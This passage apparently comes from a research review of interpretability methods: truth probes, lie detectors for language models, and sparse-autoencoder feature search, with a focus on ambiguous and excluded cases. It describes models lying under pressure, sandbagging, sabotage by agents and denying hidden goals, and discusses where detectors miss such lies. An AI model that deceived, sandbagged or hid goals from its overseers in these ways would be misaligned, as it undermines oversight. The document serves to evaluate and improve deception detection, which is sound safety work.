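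With the stronger of two shifts, the normalised effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction (statistically significant in 41 of the 48 combinations), 0.411 for the truth-and-polarity probe (40 of 48), 0.334 for the SVM (34 of 48) and 0.155 for the difference of means (24 of 48). The difference-of-means direction, the simplest and a very common choice, had by far the weakest influence.

These results provide little evidence about the third region. The truth-and-polarity probe had no "neither" statements in its training data, yet its effect was almost as large as sAwMIL's, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.332–0.491 and 0.357–0.520). The measure ignores the sign of an effect, so it also counts directions that make the correct ending less likely. All four directions were for truth, and nobody shifted activations along the "neither" direction to see whether the model then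 expressed doubt.

### An invented name is also an unfamiliar one

The "neither" probe may be detecting unfamiliar names rather than a missing truth value. Every "neither" statement in the three datasets contains names that the model has never seen, while most names in the other statements are probably familiar, so a probe that detected only unfamiliar names could score well. The transfer between datasets doesn't rule this out, because all three use invented names.

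Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" relative to a model's knowledge, so the label should partly capture unfamiliarity. But unfamiliar names and missing truth values don't always occur together. Fiction provides familiar names without a real-world truth value, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is about the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob.

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added such statements to the same three datasets. They measured familiarity by the probability that a model gives to the key names in a statement. Familiarity was generally highest for real names, lower for fictional ones and lowest for invented ones.

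They then trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, relabelled one kind of "neither" statement as true, and trained it again. The activations stay the same, so any change in the probe's classifications comes from the labels. If the relabelled statements occupy a separate region, the boundary can shift to include them and still separate true from false statements as before. If they are mixed in with the true and false statements, the new boundary has to misclassify some of those.

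In the first version of the study, with 16 models, relabelling the statements with invented names changed 4.8% of the verdicts on cities, 12.2% on medicines and 40.6% on word definitions. Relabelling the fictional statements changed at most 8.2%. For word definitions, the truth direction often turned by nearly 90 degrees when the statements with invented names were labelled "true". Part of that turn is expected, because the relabelled statements then made up 59% of the "true" class.

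The largest figure didn't hold up in a revised version with 21 models, where the share of true statements that lost their label was almost always under 10%. For medicines and word definitions, invented names still tended to cause more changes than fictional ones. The truth direction therefore depends somewhat on how researchers label the "neither" statements, but the revised results don't suggest that such labels routinely change it greatly.

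The study also suggests that fictional and invented-name statements may not share a single "neither" region. In the first version, the activations of fictional statements were far from those of true, false and invented-name statements, while those of invented-name statements were fairly close to those of true and false ones. However, the distance measure compares one activation number at a time, so it could miss a direction that the two groups share. The fictional names also have unusual spellings, which could account for some of the distance.

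### Vague, contested and half-true claims

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used only simple statements about two things, such as a city and a country. They argue that to test whether a probe finds truth, the true and false examples must be true or false regardless of context. This is reasonable for a first test, but it excludes most of the claims that people argue about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list contested and underspecified claims among those that a two-class probe can't represent, but their datasets contain none. Dies and colleagues also leave disputed claims and opinions to future work.

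"Istanbul is located in Asia" would be a useful test, because the names are familiar and the city is partly in Asia and partly in Europe. If half-true statements lie halfway between true and false ones, a two-class probe should give this statement a score near zero. If models have a general signal for "neither", sAwMIL's "neither" probe should respond to the statement. If that probe detects unfamiliar names instead, it shouldn't respond, and sAwMIL would probably class the statement as true or false. The good results on Staakess don't indicate which outcome to expect.

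If truth probes partly track common belief, a claim that most people accept but experts dispute might score well above zero. That score would reflect the claim's popularity more than the state of the evidence, and testing the probe on a dataset of city locations wouldn't reveal this problem.

### Probes for ambiguous questions

Other work suggests that models carry a separate signal for ambiguity. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) compared clear questions with questions that lack a key detail such as a time or place. They trained a linear probe for each of three models on 400 questions of each kind and tested it on 1,000 of each. The probes were between 91% and 97% accurate on two datasets. A few entries in the activation vector, sometimes only one, carried most of the signal. In each model, the same entry had the largest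 weight on both datasets.

The inputs here are questions, which are neither true nor false even when they are clear, so a middling truth score is unlikely to explain the probe's success. Nikas and colleagues used an ambiguity direction for steering, which also suggests a signal distinct from truth. But neither study compares its ambiguity direction with a truth probe or with sAwMIL's "neither" direction, so it isn't known whether ambiguity, fiction and unfamiliar names share a signal.

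The ambiguity probes are also trained on contrasting examples. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, took clear medical questions from existing datasets and had GPT-4o make each one vague by removing details, using broader terms or adding a mild contradiction. The activations of the two versions formed well-separated groups in several layers. Because GPT-4o wrote only the vague versions, some of that separation could come from its style or from the length of the questions.

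Liu and colleagues considered graded labels but decided against them, arguing that people disagree about fine differences in ambiguity and that a probe trained on two classes still produces scores between 0 and 1 that can reflect degrees. People do disagree about these differences, but a continuous score doesn't have to track the degree of ambiguity. To check whether it does, they would need questions of intermediate ambiguity, such as one that gives a patient's age and symptoms but omits one of the medicines they take.

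## Deception detectors and disputed cases of lying

A truth probe that scores "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as true has made an error. It is harder to tell whether a language model that writes this sentence has lied, because most research in this area defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The model may have the fact wrong, or it may be unsure and write Canberra on one attempt and Sydney on the next. It may be playing a quiz contestant who gets answers wrong, or training may have made it tend to agree with whichever city the user mentions. All of these produce the same sentence as a lie, so many possible cases of deception are ambiguous, and identifying the clear ones requires evidence about what the model believes.

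Random variation alone can produce many apparent lies. In a common test, researchers ask a model a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and count a switch to the wrong answer as a lie. Suppose an unsure model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time, and a user's remark in favour of Sydney has no effect on it. The model will still answer Canberra first and Sydney second in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of trials, and researchers will count each of these as a lie.

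### Can anyone know the right label?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need to evaluate such a detector. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Measuring a detector's errors requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. These labels are hard to assign because they depend on what the model believes and is trying to do, and behaviour that looks deceptive often has a simpler explanation.

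One such explanation is that the behavior is a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be exploiting its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the stick insect than like a poker player who bluffs. A detector that works on deliberate deception, such as bluffing, might give a reflex a low score, which isn't obviously a mistake.

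Role-play is another source of disputed cases. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all the documents were secure, but it also wrote stage directions about snapping to attention, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked four models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, most rated the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Asking the question may itself have lowered the ratings, so they are weak evidence about what the models represent while playing a role.

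A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect. If the first prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, then "I am Qwen" was an honest error, even though it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere.

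The problems so far concern how to find the correct label. Smith and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that for current models the correct label is "in the worst case possibly underdetermined". They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour. An observer can guess an animal's goal, such as food, and infer its belief from its action. This is harder with a language model because its goals and beliefs are both uncertain, its beliefs shift with the prompt, and a chatbot does little besides talk, so there are few actions to check its words against. If two combinations of belief and goal predict the same behaviour in every situation of interest, there may be no fact about which is correct.

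This stronger claim depends on Dennett's account. Some philosophers hold that a belief requires an internal structure that represents its content. On their view, the agent's reply to the President could have a definite label that nobody can yet determine. Leaving out a case whose label is merely unknown may hide a detector's error, whereas leaving out one with no correct label, like the message "Should I take it?", doesn't inflate the detector's accuracy.

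Smith and colleagues think the problem is tractable to some degree, and their own experiments suggest ways to make progress on single cases. For example, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always broke the persona in MASK prompts, which distinguishes those prompts from the one about Qwen. They also consider having detectors target known falsehoods instead of deception, so that researchers wouldn't have to establish intent. Researchers would still have to establish what the model believes, and role-play and changed beliefs would cause the same problems.

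### Two hundred thousand examples and a judge

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to establish models' beliefs on a large scale. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models, in 12 settings designed to make the models lie. They first asked a question neutrally to record the model's belief, then asked it again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. In one setting, the model speaks for a drug company and blames a recall on faulty packaging when the real concern is contamination. In another, the model plays chess under the threat of deletion if its rating gets too high, and picks a losing move. In a third, a star marks a wrong answer after examples in which it marked the right one, and the model chooses the starred answer, then justifies it without mentioning the star.

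The first labels were based on signals such as a changed answer and turned out to be noisy. When OpenAI's GPT-5 relabeled the examples with access to the ground truth, about 25% of the labels changed. The figure was 46% for self-sycophancy, which tests whether a model rates a message differently when the prompt presents it as the model's own. For sycophancy in general, many of the original "lies" were probably random changes of answer like those in the Canberra example.

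Hopkins and colleagues describe this step as removing borderline cases. But the judge's instructions allow only two labels, "lie" and "not lie", and honest mistakes, expressions of uncertainty and unsupported claims that no evidence contradicts all count as "not lie". Many borderline cases therefore seem to have been labelled "not lie" rather than removed. Because this leaves ambiguous cases among the honest examples, the test is probably harder than one that drops unclear cases from both classes.

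The instructions also tell the judge, GPT-5, not to infer intent and to count omissions, evasions and misleading truths as lies. That is broader than the study's own definition, which requires the model to say something it knows is false. One human annotator checked the judge on about ten examples in most categories, and they agreed on 60% to 100% of them, depending on the category. The check didn't cover self-sycophancy, where the judge had changed the most labels.

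### Good scores on familiar lies, weak ones on new types

The detectors in this study are fine-tuned language models, not activation probes. The researchers trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to read a transcript and answer the question "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples per category, and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types seen in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting a model without fine-tuning. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets didn't improve transfer. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, detected its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked.

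Detectors transferred better to settings that superficially resembled their training data. Detectors trained on models that denied being able to work with text-based pictures did well on the chess setting, where models also claim to be unable to do something. Detectors trained on factual lies did poorly on role-play.

The experiment can't show whether the treatment of borderline cases is to blame, because the study doesn't compare detectors trained or tested with and without the judge's changes. Hopkins and colleagues offer three other explanations. In the star setting, the model may have no access to the cause of its own choice, in which case it is making up a reason rather than hiding the real one. Some sycophantic answers may be reflexes, in which case the detector learned a pattern of agreement. And a model that plays a spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in the role, in which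 case the label "lie" would be wrong and the detector would have learned to detect a change of context. The fine-tuning method may also matter, since the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights.

Wrong labels alone could also lower the transfer figure. If a quarter of the labels in each class were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.75. The label error rate after GPT-5's pass is unknown, so the effect of wrong labels can't be separated from a failure of the detector.

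### Activation probes on ten collections

Activation probes show a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar lies. The performance of Natarajan and colleagues' default probe varied widely with the type of deception, and was generally well below that of probes trained on the test collections themselves. They also trained 16 targeted probes on instructions for specific types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The table gives the AUROC of the default probe and the best targeted probe on each collection.

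| Type of deception | Default probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten collections | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The scores in the right-hand column are biased upward because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each collection after seeing its results there. A single probe chosen on separate data averaged 0.721. The probe that scored best on one half of a collection also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes aren't just noise.

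The study states no exclusion rule, but it uses collections from earlier work that were built with such rules. Some are from Liars' Bench, a set of honest and dishonest model replies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that in the benchmark's instructed-deception setting, a reply counts as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The number of exclusions can't be worked out from the published class sizes. For one collection, the two classes add up to 900 of 1,136 examples. For two others, they add up to more than the total, so at least some of the figures must be misprints.

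On the questions about known facts, the default probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, a prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson and asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model told the truth, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe may respond to honesty in a role that calls for a lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) supports a similar reading. Its probes could distinguish honest from deceptive instructions even when the model's response contained no claim that could be a lie, so a high AUROC on such a contrast isn't enough to show that a probe detects lying.

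### Sabotage, censorship and hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes for known falsehoods, from linear probes to small transformers, on several kinds of deception. Each test had its own rule for which examples to leave out.

| Test | Not scored | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by software agents | Episodes that kept exceeding the length limit, in one of two benchmarks | 0.987 and 0.980 for the best probes |
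| Politically censored answers | Answers with a judge score from 10 to 90 out of 100 | At least 0.98, except on the smallest model |
| Switching answers after a hint | Questions without the same neutral answer ten times out of ten, and replies that mention the hint | Near 1 for the best probes on larger Qwen models |
| Denying a hidden goal | Answers that were neither a lie nor honest, and denials that didn't match the model's written reasoning | 0.63 to 0.997 across eight models |

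The censorship test has the widest gap. An answer might score 50 if it repeats the Chinese government's account of an event but adds that others dispute it, and it would then count neither for nor against the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept sampling answers until each class had at least 100, so the final sample sizes don't show how many fell in between. The 0.98 figure therefore applies only to blatant falsehoods and fully truthful answers.

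The rule for hints handles random variation well. A model that gives its preferred answer 60% of the time has only a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of giving it ten times in a row. But the rule also removes the questions on which the model holds a weak belief, and pressure may change its answers to those questions most easily.

The sabotage test, by contrast, keeps its ambiguous steps, so dropping them doesn't explain its high AUROC. A judge finds the first step at which the agent works on a hidden task, and every later step counts as positive, even if it only serves the legitimate task. Sabotage is also a narrower target than deception in general. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which tested probes on agents, a probe caught 56.8% of positives at a 2% false positive rate when the target was falsification alone. The detection rate fell to 35.9% when the target also included concealment and equivocation.

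The probes had AUROCs above 0.90 on five of the eight models with hidden goals, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. A simple baseline, which compares how likely the model is to admit or deny that its answer was untruthful, had a similar median. One of the eight models promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers at a 2% false positive rate, but flagged only 2% of its denials to users of the free service. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, the denial isn't a lie by their definition, although an auditor would still want to know about the goal.

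### Deciding the role-play cases by definition

Researchers can also settle disputed cases in advance. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says in its default assistant role. A model playing a flat-earther is therefore lying when it denies that the Earth is round, even if the persona believes what it says. They chose this rule for safety reasons, because users encounter the same false content either way.

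One dataset for testing deception probes has 8,916 responses from three models in 15 personas, including a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. It includes a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and clearly denied the fact in character, which excludes cases where a model only partly adopted the persona. Most of the earlier probes tested on it had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 for one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B. But every lie in this test follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the ordinary prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt.

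The researchers then placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt. One probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328, while a third's barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. In a further test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception gave inverted scores elsewhere. Many of these probes seem to score obedience as honesty. The researchers also trained a new probe on data that included examples of the model following an instruction to answer falsely. It scored 0.976 with the shared persona prompt.

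This is a good reason to include role-play in a test. The probes looked reliable on easy contrasts, but the disputed cases revealed a confound that also matters for undisputed lies. Which probes pass still depends on how lying is defined, since someone who thinks an actor isn't lying would count a low lie score for the flat-earther as correct.

### Starting with lies that nobody disputes

It makes sense to test a detector on undisputed lies before testing it on role-play and reflexes. Clean labels make its failures easier to interpret, and if it misses plain lies, its scores on role-play hardly matter.

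In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) took this approach at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained 13 models to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. One set of models assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, such a model uses feminine forms, but when asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers discarded responses in which the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also built a set of prompted lies, using only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

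The probes did well on the prompted lies and much worse on the trained ones. For the type of probe Natarajan and colleagues used by default, median balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A second probe, which reads the activation as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. AUROC was better, at 0.75 for both, so part of the problem was a threshold set on ordinary conversations. Success on one set of fairly clear lies therefore didn't carry over to another set with stronger evidence of belief. Validation figures can also depend on technical details. When Cooney and colleagues corrected how an earlier study had set its threshold, the detection rate of that study's probe on role-play fell from 96% to 73.2%.

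Cooney and colleagues also acknowledge a circularity. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers need a method that reveals the belief, and such a method is itself a lie detector. A set of verified lies can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect. In this study, a language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed. The test would have excluded lies that leave no trace in the reasoning, which are the ones an activation probe would be most useful for detecting.

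Even verified lies can become disputed. Cooney and colleagues trained some models to underperform on maths, and these models reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. When one of these models denied the behaviour, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of only 0.63. They argue that the model may not believe it has the goal of underperforming when asked. In support, they report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. This is reasonable evidence, but the example may also have made a lie easier to detect. If researchers used this argument to relabel every lie that their probe missed, they could never show that the probe had failed.

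Most of these tests leave out lies by omission. In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI entered a lie-detection competition that, like Liars' Bench, treated a model's consistent answers as its beliefs. The team warns that an agent on a long task can mislead through omissions and slanted reporting without making a clearly false claim. All five linear probes it tested gave significantly inverted results on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

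Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for a detector, and validation on clear lies supports the first much better than the second. The first is as one tool among several in an audit, where investigators can use a score that merely correlates with lying to decide where to look. The second is to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". Suppose the chance was 10% before the test, and the detector catches 90% of verified lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest denials. If it doesn't flag the model's denial, the chance falls to about 1.2%. But if it catches only half of the lies that nobody could have verified, and this model's lie would be one of them, the chance falls only to about 5.5%, which is too high to support the claim. We can't tell from the validation set which detection rate applies.

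## Finding features by comparing clear cases

The latents of a sparse autoencoder are unlabeled, so researchers who want one for a particular property, such as deception, have to search for it. They usually count how often each latent fires (has a strength above zero) in two classes of clear examples, rank the latents by the difference, and name the top one after the contrast between the classes. If they drop the ambiguous examples before counting, those examples don't affect which latent they choose or what they call it.

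### The search for a latent that recognises names

Ferrando and colleagues used this method in their study of name recognition. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked two small Gemma 2 models for details such as a player's birthplace or a song's album. They counted a name as known if the model got two or more details right and unknown if it got none, which excluded names with exactly one right answer. Their table of entity counts lists the four types but not how many names were known, unknown or excluded.

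They then ran the model on prompts containing the remaining names and recorded which latents fired at the end of each name. The separation score of an "unknown" latent is

separation = share of unknown names on which it fires − share of known names on which it fires

For a "known" latent, the subtraction is reversed. A score of 1 means the latent fires on every name in one class and on none in the other.

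A latent might do this for films but not for songs. To find latents that work for all four types, the researchers scored each latent on each type separately and ranked it by its lowest score. A latent that scores 0.9 on players, films and cities but 0.3 on songs therefore ranks below one that scores 0.6 on all four. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of tokens (words or pieces of words) in random text. In Gemma 2 2B, the top-ranked "known" latent fires on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the top-ranked "unknown" latent fires on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

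The researchers split the names into 50% for training, 10% for validation and 40% for testing. The high separation scores they report come from the training half, which they also used to select the latents. Choosing the best of several hundred thousand latents inflates its score slightly, but with thousands of names per type, luck should add only a few hundredths. Testing on held-out names can correct for this, but it can't show what the latents do on partly known names, because the labelling rule excludes those names from every part of the split.

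Another check used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the smallest possible share of songs on which neither latent fired.

| Model | "Known" latent fires | "Unknown" latent fires | Neither fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | At least 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | At least 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | At least 10.6% |

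On the new songs, the "unknown" latents fire much more often than the "known" ones, as they should. But in the smallest model, at least two in five songs activate neither latent, so the pair doesn't sort even these names into two groups. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data, for instance because an older song has the same name. New songs are also clear cases of unknown names, so they don't show how the latents respond to the names that the researchers discarded.

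### How the discarded names could change the winner

Suppose a model gets no details right for 40% of names, exactly one right for 25%, and two or more right for 35%. An "unknown" latent fires on 90%, 55% and 10% of the names in these groups, respectively. If we drop the middle group, the latent's separation is the difference between its firing rates on the other two, 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

Counting the middle names as unknown would make the latent's firing rate on unknown names (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.55)/0.65 = 77%, and the separation would be 0.67. Counting them as known would make its firing rate on known names (0.25 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.10)/0.60 = 29%, and the separation would be 0.61. The right figure depends on what the latent is claimed to detect. If the claim is that it detects names the model has no information about, the middle names belong with the known ones, and the separation is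 0.61.

Dropping the middle can also change which latent wins. The table adds three more invented latents to the one above, which is latent A.

| Latent | Fires on names with 0, 1, 2+ details right | Middle dropped | Middle counted as unknown | Middle counted as known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 55%, 10% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| B | 86%, 86%, 10% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| C | 86%, 10%, 10% | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
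| D | 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.00 | 0.27 | −0.29 |

A search that leaves out the partly known names selects latent A. But B is better at finding names for which the model gets fewer than two details right, and C is better at finding names for which it gets none right. B and C tie in this search, although they behave differently on at least three quarters of the partly known names. Latent D fires mainly on partly known names, so it might be the most useful of the four for warning that an answer is half right, but the search would never select it because its separation is zero.

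The labelling rule also leaves some half-known names in the "known" class. The paper lists three details for players and six for films, but two right answers are enough for either to count as known. A film therefore counts as known even if the model gets only its genre and one other detail right. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model may guess some details, and say they wanted a reasonable division rather than perfect labels. Such a division is enough for finding candidate latents, but not for working out what those latents detect.

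### A switch, a degree of familiarity, or fame

The selected latent might simply switch on when the model recognises a name, or its strength might grow with the number of facts the model has learned about that name. It might also respond to fame, meaning how often the name appears in the training text, even if the model has learned no facts about it. These possibilities are hard to tell apart on clear cases, because names about which a model has learned several facts are mostly famous.

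Testing partly known names would help, but counting how often the latent fires on them wouldn't be enough. In the autoencoders used for Gemma, a latent is zero until an underlying signal passes a learned threshold. If a latent fires on 55% of the partly known names, the model may recognise about half of them fully and the rest not at all, or the signal may rise smoothly with knowledge and pass the threshold for about half of them. Plotting the signal before the threshold is applied against the number of right answers could distinguish these two cases.

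A limited search of later work found no such test. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits the same two latents in Gemma 2 2B, but it uses the released names and labels, which have no class for partly known names.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents respond to how predictable a token is from the text before it. This is related to fame, since the end of a famous film title is easy to predict. On a large sample of web text, the correlation between each latent and predictability was never above 0.07, which they call negligible. But a latent that rarely fires can't have a large correlation with predictability. The "known" latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on 0.6% of tokens. If those tokens were one standard deviation more predictable than average, and the latent were simply on or off, the correlation would be only about 0.08. The measured 0.07 therefore doesn't rule out a strong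 link for that latent. The evidence against a link is better for the "unknown" latent in the same model, where the correlation is zero.

A measure can track how familiar a name is to a language model without tracking whether the model answers correctly about that person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a family of Polish language models on the names of athletes. A measure of how the activations spread out separated famous athletes from obscure real ones almost perfectly, with scores from 0.971 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance. Yet by the strictest grading, the smallest model got none of the 42 famous athletes right, and the largest got 19. The measure isn't a sparse autoencoder latent, but a latent that behaved the same way could easily be mistaken for a detector of knowledge.

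Other studies also find only a loose link between fame and knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked models 557 factual questions about things such as museums and bridges. The number of Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity had a correlation of 0.50 with how well models recognised it, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Fame also helped more with names than with dates, so models would know many prominent entities only partly.

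The link between an entity's popularity and a model's knowledge of it also depends on the model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured recall, the share of an entity's facts that a model could produce. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.24 for the least popular entities to 0.39 for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 at every level. A latent that tracks popularity could therefore look like a knowledge detector in one model and not in another.

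### Keeping a band for partial knowledge

Some recent studies include a category for partial knowledge. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and in English, and sampled eight answers to each question. They called a fact known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise.

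For Gemma-4-31B in Arabic, 12.9% of the facts were known, 83.1% were unknown, and the remaining 4% or so were weak. Weak facts therefore made up nearly a quarter of the known and weak facts combined.

Weak labels were also the least stable. When the researchers sampled eight new answers for each of 5,004 facts from a smaller Gemma model, 98.9% of the unknown facts and 93.3% of the known ones kept their label, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. Chance can produce much of this instability. If a model answers a question correctly 25% of the time, a sample of eight answers will lead to the label "weak" only 63% of the time. Such noise is the usual reason for dropping the middle group, but researchers could instead record the number of right answers out of eight, which would avoid forcing borderline facts into one of three categories.

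Aijaz and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict from a question's activations whether the model knows the answer. The AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.95 for three models. A fact's popularity alone gave at most 0.60, so popularity explains little of this result. But the probes were trained and tested only on known facts and on facts with no right answers out of eight. Although the study labels a middle band of weak facts, it leaves probing them to future work.

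The work of labelling the band is a weak reason for leaving it out. When a single answer was used to flag unknown facts, 91% to 97% of the flagged facts really were unknown. Separating known facts from weak ones took at least four answers, but few facts need this extra sampling. The researchers estimate that sampling every fact once, and more often only where needed, could cut the work of labelling by a factor of two to three.

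In *Know More, Know Clearer*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) use repeated answers to sort questions into "mastered", "confused" and "missing", then build different training data for each group. They also find that average accuracy falls along a smooth curve as the model's uncertainty rises. Repeated answers to the same question are better evidence than this curve about whether knowledge comes in degrees. The average would fall smoothly even if the model either knew each answer or didn't, provided the share of known answers shrank as uncertainty rose.

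These bands are for single facts, while Ferrando and colleagues graded names. A model might always get a player's team right and always get the birthplace and birth date wrong. None of these facts would be weak, but the name would still fall in the discarded middle. So the small share of weak facts doesn't show that few names are partly known.

The same researchers also searched for a latent that predicts whether a single answer will be right. This time they compared how strongly latents fired, not just how often, and left out questions the model declined to answer. The best latent they found in Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out data. It fires on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

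### Explanations written from the strongest activations

Naming a latent after the contrast used to find it can be misleading. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the latents that best separated the classes in a range of datasets. In a dataset about whether historical figures are male, one of the top latents fires on references to women. Some other top latents seemed unrelated to the meaning of their dataset.

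Researchers therefore also look at what makes a latent fire in ordinary text. They show a language model some texts that activate the latent and ask for a short explanation. In a test called detection, another language model uses the explanation to predict which new texts activate the latent. If researchers choose only the texts with the strongest activations for both steps, they leave out another kind of middle case, the texts that activate the latent weakly or moderately.

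In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared explanations written from a latent's strongest activations with explanations written from a broader sample, for more than 500 latents. They tested each explanation on 100 texts that didn't activate the latent and 100 that did, including ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths. Explanations from the strongest activations were better at ruling out texts that didn't activate the latent, but they missed more of the texts that activated it weakly. Their average accuracy was lower, which a test on only the strongest activations would have hidden.

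One latent fires most strongly on the word "buffer". When the language model saw only the strongest activations, it described the latent as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, and detection accuracy was 74%. When it saw the broader sample, it added "buff" and "Buffy", as in the television series, and accuracy rose to 93%. The latent seems to respond to a string of letters more than to an idea, which the strongest activations didn't reveal.

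But a broader sample can also make an explanation worse. For another latent, the strongest activations led to an explanation about food and leftovers that was 89% accurate. The broader sample led to a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles that was 54% accurate, barely better than guessing. Weak activations may be noise or may be part of what the latent represents, and a researcher has to look at them to find out. In either case, testing explanations across the whole range of activations is useful because it shows which one predicts more of the latent's behaviour.

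Papers differ in how much of a latent's activation range they sample. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, checks each explanation on 14 texts: ten random ones, the two with the strongest activations, and two drawn with a preference for strong activations. Probably no more than a couple of these have middling activations. Two papers from November 2026 sample more widely. *DECODE* (2026) takes five activating texts from each quarter of a latent's range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes explanations from up to ten of the strongest activating texts plus five from each quarter, and tests them on up to 50 texts from across the range.

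### Why random inactive text is too easy

Even when a test includes the whole range of activations, it can give a high score to an explanation that is too broad. Suppose a latent fires on one text in 1,000, always about dogs, and the explanation is "pets", which covers twice as many texts. Half of the texts that fit the explanation don't activate the latent, but they make up only about 0.1% of all inactive texts, so the explanation's AUROC is 0.9995. If the test uses 25 random inactive texts, there is only about a 2.5% chance that any of them is about a pet other than a dog.

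Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used this problem to test the scoring methods. They started with the correct labels for a unit, such as a neuron or a probe, and added wrong positive labels at random until there were twice as many positives. A sound scoring method should give the altered labels a lower score. They also ran the opposite test, removing half of the correct labels. Only five of the 18 scoring methods passed both tests.

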